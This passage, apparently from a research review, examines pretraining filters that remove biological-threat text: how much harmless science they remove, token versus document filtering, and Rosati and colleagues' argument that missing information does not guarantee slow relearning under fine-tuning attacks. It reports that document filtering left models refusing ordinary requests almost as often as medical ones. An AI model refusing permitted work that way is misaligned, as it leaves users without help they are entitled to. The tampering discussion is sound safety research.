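Harmless science makes up much of what the filter removes. In tests on labelled documents, the list of terms caught 98% of the texts related to biological threats, but only 44% to 58% of the documents it flagged were related to them. The list includes "bioinformatics", "memory B cells" and "inactivated vaccine". The share of flagged documents that are harmless is probably higher on the web, where hazardous texts are rarer. O'Brien and colleagues built a version with the classifier's cutoff at 50%, which removed only 0.94% of the web documents, while the list alone removed 8.42%. By the classifier's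 estimate, about eight in nine of the documents that the list removed were more likely harmless than hazardous.

The benchmarks in Deep Ignorance barely show this loss, perhaps because few of their questions depend on such texts. Glarou and Jaggi's results show it more clearly. Their document filter removed a fifth of the training text, and although they wanted to keep biology, the model's loss on biology questions rose about a third as much as its loss on medical questions. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could affect a model in ways that standard tests miss, and expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

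Filtering single tokens removes less text than filtering whole documents. A news report about a war may contain one paragraph on a disease, and a document filter has to keep or reject the whole report. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to mark the medical tokens, then hid those tokens from the model and trained it on the rest. When both methods reduced medical ability equally, token filtering did less damage to the model's ability in biology. Token filtering also became more effective as models got larger. An unfiltered model needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation to match the medical ability of their largest token-filtered model, and about 1/30 to match that of the largest document-filtered model.

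Filtering can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. After token filtering that hid the medical words, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without a notable rise in other refusals. A developer who filters documents may therefore face over-refusal later.

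### Whether ignorance guarantees slow relearning

The intuitive case for filtering is that if the information isn't in the weights, an attacker has to put it there, which takes a lot of training. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue that the absence of the information doesn't imply that adding it takes a lot of training. Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

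Rosati and colleagues define information as mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. It is zero if knowing a model's weights tells you nothing about the hazardous data. They prove that no value of this measure, including zero, can by itself guarantee slow relearning. Relearning speed also depends on where training starts and on how the model's outputs respond when the weights change.

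Their simplest example is a model with a single parameter θ, which is also its prediction for every input. θ starts at 0. All the training examples are safe and have the correct answer 0, except for one hazardous example whose answer Y is either 1 or −1, with equal probability. The loss is ½(θ − y)², where y is the correct answer for the current example, and each training step moves θ a fraction η of the way towards that answer. If k safe examples come after the hazardous one, the final parameter is

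θ = η(1 − η)ᵏ Y.

With five examples and η = 0.5, θ ends at 0.5Y if the hazardous example comes last. If it comes first, the four safe examples that follow shrink θ to about 0.03Y. In both cases the sign of θ reveals Y with certainty, so the two models contain exactly the same information about Y.

Suppose an attacker trains on the hazardous example until the loss is at most 0.01, and each step closes 10% of the remaining distance to Y. This takes 12 steps if the hazardous example came last in the original training and 19 if it came first. A model never trained on the example ends at θ = 0, contains no information about Y and also needs 19 steps. So in this case, putting the hazardous example first slows the attacker as much as leaving it out.

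Rosati and colleagues also tested the effect of training order in Pythia-160M, a small language model. They kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and varied when it occurred relative to other training. The model tended to relearn the task faster when the original training on it had come later.

The one-parameter model shows that relearning times can differ even when the information is equal. Another of their examples shows that a model without the information can relearn quickly. The input X is 1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model predicts aX. At release a is 0, so the prediction is always 0 and reveals nothing about the answer. One training step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model is then always right. It relearns at once because its input already contains everything the task needs. Similarly, a language model with good general knowledge of biology might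 need little training to learn a hazardous fact that its developer had filtered out.

Rosati and colleagues also found that the filtered model's advantage on the Deep Ignorance checkpoints could vanish or reverse when they expressed the same function in different weights. They conclude that the tamper resistance in Deep Ignorance consists of "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad. They ran three attacks on each version of a model, and each attack lasted 293 steps, compared with up to 10,000 in the original study. They tested recovery on only 100 questions, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The questions came from the full WMDP biology set, which includes some that models can guess from the options alone, so some of the measured recovery may have been better guessing.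 Elsewhere in the paper, they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget, and say that filtering can still be useful.

Their mathematical argument doesn't depend on the size of the experiment. It means that showing a model never saw the material isn't enough, in a safety case, to establish that an attacker will need a long time to teach it. The experiment also casts doubt on the idea that the gap O'Brien and colleagues measured reflects only missing information. Part of the gap may depend on how well a particular attack suits a particular set of weights. The 10,000-step figure is therefore weak evidence about attackers who adapt their methods to the model.

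The filtered models still have low hazardous knowledge at release, and their general ability scores don't change, because two sets of weights that express the same function give the same answers to every question. Rosati and colleagues also didn't repeat the comparison with circuit breakers or the harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, where the filtered models did much better.

O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply. On the download page for their baseline model, *deep ignorance unfiltered*, they had invited others to look for situations where filtering resists tampering less well than it did in their experiments. A more decisive test would run the full 10,000 steps on several equivalent versions of each model and use the questions whose answers models can't guess.
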